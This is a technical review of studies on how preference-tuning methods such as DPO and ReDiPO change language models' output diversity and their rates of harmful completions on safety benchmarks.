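Whether tuning narrows a model's outputs depends a lot on what labellers like. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the ideal policy can be more or less concentrated than human answers, depending on the reward and the reference model. It measures concentration by the chance that two samples are identical, $\sum_y\pi(y)^2$. This is 33.5% for a model that answers boxing 50% of the time, judo 20%, and eskrima and fencing 15% each. If labellers liked the rarer sports just enough to make all four equally common, tuning would reduce it to 25%.

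### Labellers and AI judges prefer familiar text

Labellers seem to prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias, confirm it in preference datasets, and argue that it is a central cause of the loss of variety after preference tuning.

Suppose the four combat sports are equally good answers, but labellers give each a small bonus for familiarity, equal to 0.1 times the log of its probability under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^2$. Boxing rises from 50% to 75%, eskrima falls from 15% to 7%, and the number of effective modes drops from 3.4 to 2.3. The blade-averse gate in the earlier example left 2.7 effective modes, so in these invented cases a mild preference for familiar answers narrows outputs more than a badly biased classifier does.

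Using AI judges instead of people may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges that seemed to favour their own writing turned out to favour any text they found easy to predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. A preference for predictable text can be reasonable, because improbable text is often defective. The paper cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature is weakly related to novelty and more strongly to incoherence.

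A safety gate can't correct typicality bias, since the familiar answer and the unusual one may both be safe.

### How much variety each stage of training removes

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses and can reduce diversity more than DPO does. Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect of both stages in Olmo 3, an open model family with published training data and intermediate versions. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks and compared the responses' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

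| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version was trained on step-by-step reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct version on a wider range of sources. Both lost about two thirds of their diversity, but at different stages. DPO reduced Think's diversity only a little, probably because supervised tuning had left little to remove. On three maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity.

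*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to a given question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In Olmo 3, however, supervised tuning caused most of the loss of diversity. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the training method.

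Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers disappearing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among the correct responses alone. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, 83% of the fall remained. For MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the fall came from the loss of wrong answers. Safety tuning needs a similar check of diversity among safe responses alone, because removing unsafe answers also lowers diversity.

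Whether diversity fell also depended on the measure. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. An AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Pairs written by a teacher model

Developers often have a stronger model write the chosen responses. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that this nearly eliminated variety in a model's summaries. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles to measure diversity.

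In most set-ups, the preference pairs came from human rankings of summaries of Reddit posts. In another, a 70-billion-parameter teacher model wrote up to three summaries of each news article. Each of these summaries was the chosen response in a pair, and the article's original summary was the rejected one. The table shows one minus mean embedding similarity.

| Examples for supervised tuning | Preference pairs | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
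|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Human-ranked, Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Reddit and news | Human-ranked, Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| News | Human-ranked, Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Teacher's news summaries | Teacher's over original | 0.07 | 0.07 |

DPO almost halved diversity in the first row and didn't change it in the third. In the last row, diversity was already 0.07 before DPO began, so imitating the teacher caused that collapse. Two other preference methods gave similar results on the teacher's data. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, scored 0.07, and ORPO, which combines a preference loss with imitation of the chosen response, scored 0.08.

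The model had picked up a template from its teacher. About 10% of its summaries opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or advises. The teacher used the template in 10.5% of its summaries, but it appeared in only about 0.2% of the human ones. On news articles, an AI judge still preferred the summaries from the DPO model trained on the teacher's data to the human summaries 78.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the one trained only on Reddit data.

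Reinforcement learning preserved more variety. PPO and GRPO, which train on fresh samples from the model scored by a reward model, ended at 0.22 and 0.25 even with the teacher's data. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training the model on its own samples keeps it from fully adopting the teacher's templates.

A safety classifier would presumably pass almost all of these news summaries. A developer who added one to this pipeline and then measured diversity could easily blame it for a loss that the teacher had caused.

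### A loss of safety under DPO

Karouzos and colleagues also ran a separate safety test, using PKU-SafeRLHF prompts about cybercrime and about violence and physical harm. They told the teacher to decline harmful requests and suggest safe alternatives where possible. For the violence prompts, they used the teacher's responses as the chosen ones and the dataset's original responses as the rejected ones.

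After OLMo-3-7B learned to imitate the teacher, OpenAI's moderation service rated 99.78% of its responses to cybercrime prompts and 95.64% to violence prompts as safe. After DPO on the teacher's pairs, these rates fell to 74.52% and 63.14%. With KTO or ORPO instead of DPO, both rates stayed above 95%.

This fall is surprising because the teacher was instructed to make the chosen responses safe. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between chosen and rejected responses can overwrite safety learned earlier, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B kept its high safety rates under the same procedure, so DPO and the teacher's pairs alone don't explain the loss.

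DPO may have lost safety because of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely. KTO and ORPO both penalise a drop in the probability of a good response more directly than DPO does, which fits the results, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was about twelve times higher for DPO than for KTO, although ORPO used the same rate as DPO without losing safety.

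The effect of DPO on safety also depends on how safe the model is to begin with. When the researchers applied DPO directly to the OLMo base model, using human-ranked cybercrime pairs, safe-response rates rose from 36% to 55% on cybercrime and from 48% to 58% on violence. DPO lowered safety in a model that was already much safer, though the preference pairs were different.

Diversity fell when Llama summarised news, and safety fell when OLMo answered harmful requests, but no single run showed both. Together, these results therefore don't establish a trade-off between safety and diversity.

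### Variety and safety measured in the same models

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, tested both properties in the same tuned models. They started from a LLaMA-7B model trained to follow instructions without any safety data, then applied several preference methods using a mixture of general and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Each safety pair contained one safe and one unsafe response, much as the contrast rule requires.

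A larger Llama model judged how often each tuned model gave a harmful answer to the 700 harmful prompts in BeaverTails, a safety benchmark. The researchers measured diversity on the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval, and ran both evaluations at a low and a high sampling temperature.

| Training | Harmful requests accepted, temperature 0.1 | Harmful requests accepted, temperature 1.0 | Embedding diversity, temperature 0.1 | Embedding diversity, temperature 1.0 |
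|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.9% | 58.1% | 0.090 | 0.288 |
| DPO | 12.6% | 11.0% | 0.090 | 0.261 |
| PPO | 18.0% | 17.9% | 0.089 | 0.302 |
| KTO | 31.2% | 28.6% | 0.080 | 0.195 |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 41.6% | 0.104 | 0.308 |

Compared with the supervised model, DPO cut the acceptance of harmful requests by about four fifths. It reduced diversity by 9% at the high temperature and did not reduce it at the low one. Raising the temperature almost tripled the DPO model's diversity without making it accept more harmful requests.

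The results for the other methods are evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and diversity. PPO made the model much safer and slightly more diverse than supervised tuning alone at the high temperature. KTO reduced diversity by about a third at that temperature and left the model less safe than DPO did.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of filtering preference data with a safety classifier. The supervised model had seen no safety data, so the improvement combines the effect of the preference method with the effect of adding safety data. The experiment had no run on unfiltered safety pairs. The acceptance rates also don't cover repeated attempts at the same request.

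The paper's table probably contains a misprint in the results for a second model, Qwen2. It gives the acceptance rate on BeaverTails as 0.4% before DPO and 42.4% afterwards. It also shows the supervised model refusing 60.3% of harmless prompts in one test where every other method refused 0.2%. Janiak and colleagues separately report how much safety dropped between datasets, and that figure fits an acceptance rate of about 60% on BeaverTails. If the 0.4% and 60.3% were swapped, DPO reduced the acceptance rate from about 60% to 42%.

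### Why a stronger model's responses made worse safety data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that using the best available model to write the chosen responses gave some of the worst safety results. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same supervised tuning, half of it on safety data. They then ran DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing only the source of the responses.

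The safety test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average ASR | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
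| GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Dataset's chosen response | Dataset's rejected response | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses where the table mentions them. Each ASR has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, but all six models were safest when they learned from their own responses. The source of the responses hardly affected general ability. In a parallel experiment with general-purpose prompts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.58 on five benchmarks whether it trained on GPT-4o's responses or only on its own.

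A developer who looked only at training loss would have picked the less safe model, the one trained with GPT-4o's responses. Its loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss with the model's own responses fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

Wang and colleagues argue that the model had found a shortcut. If all the chosen responses sound like GPT-4o and all the rejected ones sound like the model itself, the model can lower the loss by moving towards GPT-4o's style without learning what makes a response safe. A pair's influence on the parameters is proportional to $1-e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss on that pair, so at a loss of 0.01 the pair has only 2% of its original influence. Once style alone has produced a wide margin between the chosen and rejected responses, further training on the pairs teaches the model little about safety.

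The researchers trained a linear classifier to guess which responses were chosen, to test how easily they could be told apart. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but the scores overlapped much more when both responses came from the same model. Across all the datasets, safety was best when the responses were moderately easy to separate. Training on pairs that were very hard to separate also led to worse safety, possibly because those pairs contained too little information about it.

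The shortcut explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't find the cue that the models used. They tried to remove the obvious candidates from the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen responses with a model's own. The attack success rate, originally 51%, was 49% after they matched response lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt.

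The rejected responses may be part of the problem. The models had already trained on safety data, so some of their own responses were probably safe, and marking those as rejected would push the models away from safe behaviour. Choosing the worst of several responses as the rejected one makes this less likely. The experiment has no ASR from before DPO, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o's responses made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

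A safety gate can't detect a stylistic shortcut because it judges the content of each response and not how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones as a group. Suppose every chosen response from GPT-4o is safe and every rejected response is unsafe. All the pairs pass the contrast rule and the swap rule. If the developer replaces GPT-4o's responses with safe ones from the model itself, the labels and the acceptance rate stay exactly the same, but the shortcut is gone. The safe-only rule has the same blind spot when both responses are safe. (The contrast rule would at least remove pairs whose rejected response is safe, which might help if those did some of the damage.)

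The developer could catch this problem with a separate check, by training a simple classifier to distinguish the chosen responses from safe responses that the model being tuned gives to the same prompts. Both groups have the same safety label, so if the classifier separates them easily, they must differ in some other way. Comparing chosen with rejected responses is less informative, because safe and unsafe text can legitimately differ in obvious ways.

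### Tuning on helpfulness pairs alone

A simpler way to lose safety is to reward only helpfulness. In the barking dog example, the ideal policy with no safety penalty raises the total probability of the two unsafe answers from 50% to 73%. DPO is working as intended here, since the sedative is labeled as better.

In the SafeDPO experiments by Kim and colleagues, DPO on helpfulness labels produced a much less safe model than DPO on "safer" labels, even without the pairs whose chosen response was unsafe. This compares finished models, so it doesn't show how much safety each one lost during tuning. In Samuel and colleagues' tests of ReDiPO, an ordinary DPO baseline became less safe than the model it started from.

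Popular preference datasets can leave this gap. UltraFeedback, which many DPO experiments use, covers instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) acknowledges that it falls short on safety risks such as toxicity and privacy. *MidPO* (2025) trains one expert on helpfulness pairs and another on safety pairs within a single system.

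Harmless helpfulness pairs might also weaken safety indirectly. A pair that ranks a useful answer above an unnecessary refusal is good training data, but it makes the model less likely to refuse, and this effect could extend to harmful requests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes evidence that DPO teaches models to bypass harmful behaviour learned in pretraining without removing it. If the behaviour is still there, later training could bring it back even without unsafe examples. A safe-only gate wouldn't prevent this, because both responses in these pairs are safe.

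Ranking the pairs by safety helps but doesn't guarantee a safe model. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, always treating the safer response as the preferred one. On AdvBench, Llama Guard 3 rated as safe only 45.2% of responses from a Mistral 7B model and 78.3% of those from Llama-3-8B.

The paper's explanation is that safe and unsafe responses usually diverge in their first few words, where the model either refuses or starts to comply. DPO adds up log probabilities over the whole response, so it can widen the margin between the two responses through later words while the opening hardly changes. A variant that emphasizes the opening more raised Mistral's safe-response rate to 82.1% on the same dataset. A low safety score after DPO can therefore come from how the loss uses the pairs, even when the labels put safety first.

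## An experiment that filters for safety and selects for diversity

Safety filtering can remove variety from preference data, and preference tuning can remove variety from a model even when the data is unfiltered. ReDiPO is meant to restore that variety. Samuel and colleagues filter candidate responses with a safety classifier, then train the model towards the more unusual ones that remain. They measured output diversity and safety before and after training in three models, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether filtered data can make a model more varied without making it less safe. It is much weaker evidence about the filter's own effect, because every ReDiPO run used the filter.

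### How ReDiPO turns unusual answers into preferred ones

The researchers took about 5,500 prompts for open questions, brainstorming and creative writing from Dolly-15k, a public set of human-written instructions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from an instruct model and 16 from the base model it was trained from. They included the base model because DPO can directly promote only responses that appear in its pairs. If an instruct model outputs "boxing" nearly every time, a pool of its own responses contains little else to promote.

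Raw base-model text makes poor training data because it often doesn't follow the instruction or trails off. The instruct model is therefore prompted to rewrite each base response in its own style while keeping the topic, answer, stance and facts. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model. The rewrites fully kept the topic in 24 cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 21 for OLMo-3-7B and 15 for Qwen3-4B, whose base responses were sometimes empty or incoherent.

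Three filters follow. The first removes responses that GPT-5.4 nano, a small general-purpose model, labels unsafe. The second, a quality filter, uses a reward model to score how well each remaining response follows the instruction, and removes any that score below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt. The scores have no fixed range, so if a prompt's average were negative, say −10, the threshold would be −8.5 and only responses scoring above average would pass. The third filter removes prompts with fewer than ten responses left, or fewer than two from the base model.

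Each surviving response $r_i$ then gets a marginal diversity score,

$$D(r_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(E(r_i),E(r_j)\big)$$

where $E(r)$ is a response's embedding and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, so only the closest other response to the same prompt counts. Two responses can form a pair if their rewards differ by at most 6, and the one with the higher $D$ becomes the chosen response. The method ranks a prompt's pairs by the gap in $D$, lets no response appear in more than 16 of them, and keeps the top quarter.

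Suppose five responses to the combat sports prompt survive (a real pool would need at least ten, and these scores are invented).

| Response | Reward | Similarity to closest other response | Marginal diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, first wording | 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Boxing, second wording | 18 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Judo | 17 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Eskrima | 15 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wrestling | 12 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

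Nine of the ten possible pairs are close enough in reward, and a quarter of those is about two pairs. The two with the widest gaps both rank eskrima above boxing, the reverse of how ordinary DPO would rank them on the same rewards.

If the safety filter had wrongly blocked eskrima, five pairs would remain eligible, and the method would keep one that ranks judo or wrestling above boxing. Training on that pair would still make the model's answers more varied, but it wouldn't directly train the model to favour eskrima. So a false positive in this pipeline mostly limits which unusual answers the model can learn.

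If the safety classifier misses an unsafe response, selecting for diversity could make the error more damaging. An unsafe response that resembles nothing else in the pool has a high marginal diversity score. In a pool of ten, it could win all nine of its pairs, and the ranking would favour keeping those pairs. Developers who select for unusual answers therefore have more reason to use a safety filter, even if unsafe responses are rare.

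### The quality filter removed far more than the safety filter

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled | 175,648 | 176,352 | 176,376 |
| Removed as unsafe | 2,114 (1.2%) | 3,586 (2.0%) | 1,834 (1.0%) |
| Removed for low quality (share of the rest) | 102,331 (59%) | 95,749 (55%) | 84,111 (48%) |
| Prompts dropped for too few responses | 3,560 (65%) | 2,392 (44%) | 2,035 (37%) |
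| Prompts left | 1,925 | 3,095 | 3,452 |
| Preference pairs | 15,957 | 25,577 | 31,185 |

The quality filter removed between 27 and 48 responses for every one that the safety filter removed. This is expected, since requests for a poem or a list of party ideas rarely lead to dangerous responses. The instruct model rewrote the base responses before the safety filter ran, so it may also have softened some unsafe ones.

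By the conditioning formula, a filter that removes 1% or 2% of responses can hardly change the overall mix, though it could still eliminate a rare kind of answer. Samuel and colleagues don't break the removals down by topic or source model, and they didn't measure how many of the blocked responses were harmless. The project's code repository, vsamuel2003's *ReDiPO*, also includes a cleaning step that drops base responses when the instruct model's response is clearly better. Their table doesn't list this step separately.

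### Diversity rose in all three models

Samuel and colleagues trained each instruct model on its own pairs with ordinary DPO. They measured diversity as distinct_10 on 100 NoveltyBench prompts, and safety as the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests. They compared ReDiPO with plain DPO, which picks pairs by reward alone, and with DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed. The ± figures are 95% margins of error.

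| Model | Training | distinct_10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Instruct model | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 4.2% ± 2.5 |
| | DPO | 2.56 ± 0.35 | 6.3% ± 2.9 |
| | DivPO | 2.57 ± 0.34 | 5.0% ± 2.7 |
| | ReDiPO | 6.00 ± 0.50 | 2.9% ± 2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Instruct model | 5.57 ± 0.58 | 10.4% ± 3.7 |
| | DPO | 5.17 ± 0.58 | 9.2% ± 3.5 |
| | DivPO | 5.23 ± 0.53 | 9.2% ± 3.8 |
| | ReDiPO | 7.43 ± 0.47 | 8.3% ± 3.5 |
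| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct model | 5.16 ± 0.55 | 22.5% ± 5.2 |
| | DPO | 3.67 ± 0.50 | 36.7% ± 6.1 |
| | DivPO | 4.97 ± 0.55 | 25.0% ± 5.4 |
| | ReDiPO | 7.42 ± 0.52 | 19.2% ± 5.0 |

The diversity gains are much larger than the margins of error. The base models scored between 8.2 and 8.8, so ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap between each instruct model and its base. Telling the instruct models to give unusual answers helped much less, with scores of 3.75 for Qwen, 6.34 for OLMo and 5.21 for Llama.

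On the combat sports prompt, the Llama instruct model answered boxing eight times out of ten, and karate and judo once each. After plain DPO, it answered boxing all ten times. After ReDiPO, it answered boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. The number of effective modes rose from about 1.9 for the instruct model to 4.4 after ReDiPO.

Longer answers don't explain the gain in diversity. On the NoveltyBench prompts, responses from Qwen and OLMo grew by about a quarter after ReDiPO, and Llama's stayed the same length. Plain DPO made OLMo's responses even longer than ReDiPO did, without making them more varied.

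A model can score well on a count of different answers even if many of them are bad, though. Zhang and colleagues, who built NoveltyBench, also measure utility, which adds up the quality of each new answer, counts repeats as zero and weights later answers less. In their tests, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave more distinct answers than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (6.74 against 5.66) but had much lower utility (2.81 against 4.63). Their classifier for deciding whether two answers differ was also only 79% accurate on held-out pairs. Samuel and colleagues report distinct_10 without utility, but they tested quality on other benchmarks, where most scores barely changed. The clearest losses were on MT-Bench for Qwen, from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, and on IFEval for Llama, from 74.3% to 68.4% of prompts.

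The kind of variety matters too, since ten different monsters could all have the same sort of backstory. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that variety in two deeper patterns in stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening, still collapsed under training methods meant to preserve diversity.

### Why DivPO gained so little here

DivPO's procedure looks similar to ReDiPO's. It forms a high-reward group and a low-reward group from the candidate responses to a prompt, then uses the most unusual response in the high-reward group as the chosen response and the most typical one in the low-reward group as the rejected response. A setting $\rho$ controls how wide the groups are. At 0%, the method simply pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one, and at 50%, the two groups together cover the whole range of rewards.

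Lanchantin and colleagues reported that DivPO greatly increased diversity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a name, a home city and a job, and counted unique values as a share of valid answers. The average was 24% for the instruct model, 20% after DPO and about 45% after DivPO. When the model trained on fresh samples throughout, DPO lowered the average to 9% and DivPO raised it to 54%.

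Those runs trained and tested on a single prompt, so the model could learn directly which names it overused. Samuel and colleagues trained on thousands of mixed prompts and tested on different ones, which is harder. Their DivPO baseline also used the model's own probability of a response to judge how unusual it was, one of the options Lanchantin and colleagues tested. The two responses in a DivPO pair differ in quality as well as rarity, so the model can lower the loss just by learning to write better answers. ReDiPO reduces this problem by requiring the two responses to have similar rewards.

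The researchers removed components of ReDiPO one at a time. Removing this limit lowered distinct_10 for OLMo only from 7.43 to 7.18, still far above the instruct model's 5.57, which suggests that the limit isn't the main reason for ReDiPO's larger gains. Among the limits they tried, looser ones also gave more variety. None of their runs shows which of the other differences held DivPO back. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, independently tested DivPO on stories and found diversity mostly just above that of plain DPO.

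### ReDiPO probably didn't make the models less safe

For every model, ReDiPO had the lowest ASR of the four versions, which Samuel and colleagues describe as an observed reduction. The reductions are small relative to the margins of error. The published rates are all consistent with a test of 240 prompts. On a test of that size, harmful completions fell from 10 to 7 for Qwen, from 25 to 20 for OLMo and from 54 to 46 for Llama.

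The paper describes these as standard requests without contextual framing, but at least 81 of the 240 must be of another kind, because HarmBench's test set has only 159 standard behaviours, according to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Several published examples attach the request to a long passage, such as a politician's biography that the model is asked to edit so that it suggests illegal campaigning.

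Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare two models on the same prompts. The researchers also report the number of prompts on which the outcome changed, which is a better comparison.

| Model | Safe before, unsafe after ReDiPO | Unsafe before, safe after ReDiPO | Rough 95% interval for the change in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 4 | −3.1 to +0.6 points |
| OLMo-3-7B | 4 | 9 | −5.0 to +0.9 points |
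| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 15 | −7.1 to +0.5 points |

The intervals, calculated from the counts, all include zero, so no single model shows a clear improvement. Across the three models, 28 responses changed from unsafe to safe and 12 from safe to unsafe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real reduction in unsafe responses, because the same prompts recur in all three tests and each model had only one training run. An 80% chance of detecting a change the size of OLMo's would require roughly 1,000 prompts.

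The upper ends of the intervals are more useful. A rise of more than about one percentage point looks unlikely in any of the three models, at least for this test. That is enough to reject the idea that a large gain in diversity must bring a large loss of safety. (The counts for ReDiPO agree exactly with the published rates. Five of the six counts for the baselines are off by between one and four prompts, possibly because they come from different runs.)

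The limit on response length may have hidden some harm. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) set the standard length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), after finding that the length could change the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. Samuel and colleagues stopped at 256 tokens. Several of the published harmful responses break off in mid-sentence, and a response cut off before it turned harmful would have counted as safe. The shorter limit applied to every model, so it affects the comparison between models less than the absolute rates.

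### The rise in Llama's attack success rate after plain DPO

The largest safety change in the experiment came from a baseline, plain DPO, which raised Llama's harmful completions from 54 to 88 out of 240, well beyond the margins of error. Qwen and OLMo showed no clear change after plain DPO.

The paper says that the plain DPO baseline used the quarter of each prompt's pairs with the largest reward differences, up to a fixed total, but neither the paper nor the instructions in vsamuel2003's repository say whether the responses came from the safety-filtered pool. If they did, the result would be a direct case of a safe-only gate failing to prevent a safety regression.

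The answer may not matter much. If the baseline drew on the same Llama candidates, the classifier had rated 98.8% of them safe before any filtering. In that case, the model became less safe after training almost entirely on responses that the classifier had rated safe, unless selecting for large reward gaps concentrated the unsafe ones among the chosen responses, which seems unlikely. Filtering out the other 1.2% would then have changed little of the training data.

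Samuel and colleagues don't explain the rise. Plain DPO harmed more than safety, since Llama's score on IFEval also fell, from 74.3% to 64.5%. Its average reply to the harmful requests grew from 60 words to 123. Pairs with large reward gaps may have taught the model to prefer full answers to short ones, making refusals less common because they are short. ReDiPO's pairs have similar rewards, so they would teach this preference less strongly. After ReDiPO, the average reply to the harmful requests was 59 words.

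### The comparison with DDPO

DDPO, the method that Chung and colleagues introduced, puts diversity into the loss instead of the choice of pairs. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the deviation $\delta_c$ of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta_c\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y_c)-\log\rho(y_r)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Deviation is a response's average distance from all the other responses to the same prompt, rescaled so that the lowest value is 0 and the average is 1. A good answer therefore has more influence on training the more it differs from the others.

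ReDiPO scores a response's diversity by its distance from its closest neighbour, which gives different results from averaging its distances from all the other responses. In a pool of eight boxing answers and two eskrima answers, with a similarity of 0.95 within each sport and 0.55 between them, every response has a near-duplicate. ReDiPO's marginal diversity is therefore 0.05 for all ten, and eskrima gets no advantage, whereas the average distance is 0.41 for eskrima and 0.14 for boxing. ReDiPO can therefore fail to favour a rare idea when two responses share it. If a safety filter wrongly blocked one of the two eskrima answers, the other's score would rise to 0.45 and it would be likely to be selected.

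Chung and colleagues trained models on stories that people had posted to a Reddit forum in response to shared prompts, and used readers' votes to measure quality. Five of the researchers then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written each set. They judged the DDPO model's sets more varied than those from plain DPO in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%.

Samuel and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 of the Reddit prompts.

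| Qwen3-4B | distinct_10 | ASR | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 2.56 | 4.2% ± 2.5 | 7.45 | 81.7% |
| DDPO on Reddit prompts | 6.83 | 29.6% ± 5.8 | 5.29 | 56.6% |
| ReDiPO on Reddit prompts | 5.88 | 7.5% ± 3.1 | 7.38 | 81.7% |

DDPO produced somewhat more variety, but with much lower safety and general ability. The two runs differed in their training text as well as their loss function, so the loss function may not be the cause. DDPO learned from the human stories, while ReDiPO learned from rewritten and filtered responses that Qwen's base and instruct models had generated. The fall in MT-Bench and IFEval suggests that imitating Reddit fiction made the model act less like an assistant, which may also have weakened its refusals. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models stayed safest when they trained on their own responses.

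The stories apparently weren't screened with ReDiPO's safety filter before training, which could also have contributed to the damage. Because the text, the filter and the loss all changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them was responsible. Training on ReDiPO's pool with the DDPO loss would isolate the effect of the loss.

ReDiPO's ASR of 7.5% here deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It corresponds to 18 harmful completions, against 10 for the instruct model and 7 for ReDiPO on the Dolly prompts. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But the pipeline was the same, including the safety filter, and this time the ASR went up. The claim that ReDiPO lowers ASR doesn't hold across its experiments, and the conclusion that it preserves safety is better supported for the Dolly prompts than for the Reddit ones.

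### Diversity from ten samples, safety from one

Samuel and colleagues generated responses differently for their two main measurements. For diversity, they sampled ten responses at a temperature of 1. For safety, they took one response by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding is a standard choice, since Mazeika and colleagues define the ASR this way for efficiency, but it is poorly suited to a method meant to change what happens when people sample repeatedly.

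Suppose an instruct model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time when sampled, and ReDiPO lowers this to 90%. Greedy decoding would most likely produce a refusal in both cases, so the ASR wouldn't change. But the chance that at least one of ten samples isn't a refusal would rise from 10% to 65%. A test that uses greedy decoding could therefore miss the kind of harm that restoring diversity might cause.

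Sampling does weaken refusals in other models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruct models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, 91.9% of sampled responses on average were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. These answers weren't necessarily harmful, and some of the prompts were harmless.

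A temperature of 2 is also much higher than the one used in the ReDiPO tests. In the relevant range, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models switched between refusing and complying at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. But the DPO model that Janiak and colleagues tested accepted no more harmful requests at temperature 1.0 than at 0.1. The size of the effect varies between models, and nobody has measured it for ReDiPO. Measuring it with ten samples on each of the 240 HarmBench prompts would take only 2,400 responses per model.

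The ASR also doesn't show whether a model judges requests better or refuses more of them. After ReDiPO, all three models gave shorter replies to the harmful requests than their instruct versions had, though Llama's were only a word shorter. Shorter replies would fit either explanation, and Samuel and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

### No run without the safety filter

None of the ablations removes the safety filter, so they can't confirm that safety filtering helps preserve alignment, although the researchers say they do. These are the runs on OLMo-3-7B, with the ASR converted to the number of harmful completions out of 240.

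| Version | distinct_10 | Harmful completions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.57 | 25 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 20 |
| Without the quality filter | 7.21 | 22 |
| Without the limit on reward differences | 7.18 | 23 |
| Without rewriting | 6.64 | 24 |
| With random pairs | 5.76 | 25 |

Choosing pairs at random from the same filtered pool removed nearly all the gain in diversity, so the gain comes from preferring unusual answers, not just from adding base-model responses. Rewriting also increased diversity. The differences in harmful completions are too small to rank the components, even the quality filter.

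The run with random pairs comes closest to testing safety filtering alone, since its data went through every filter but weren't selected for unusual answers. The number of harmful completions didn't change. This suggests that the filtered data alone didn't improve safety, but it can't show whether unfiltered data would have made the model less safe.

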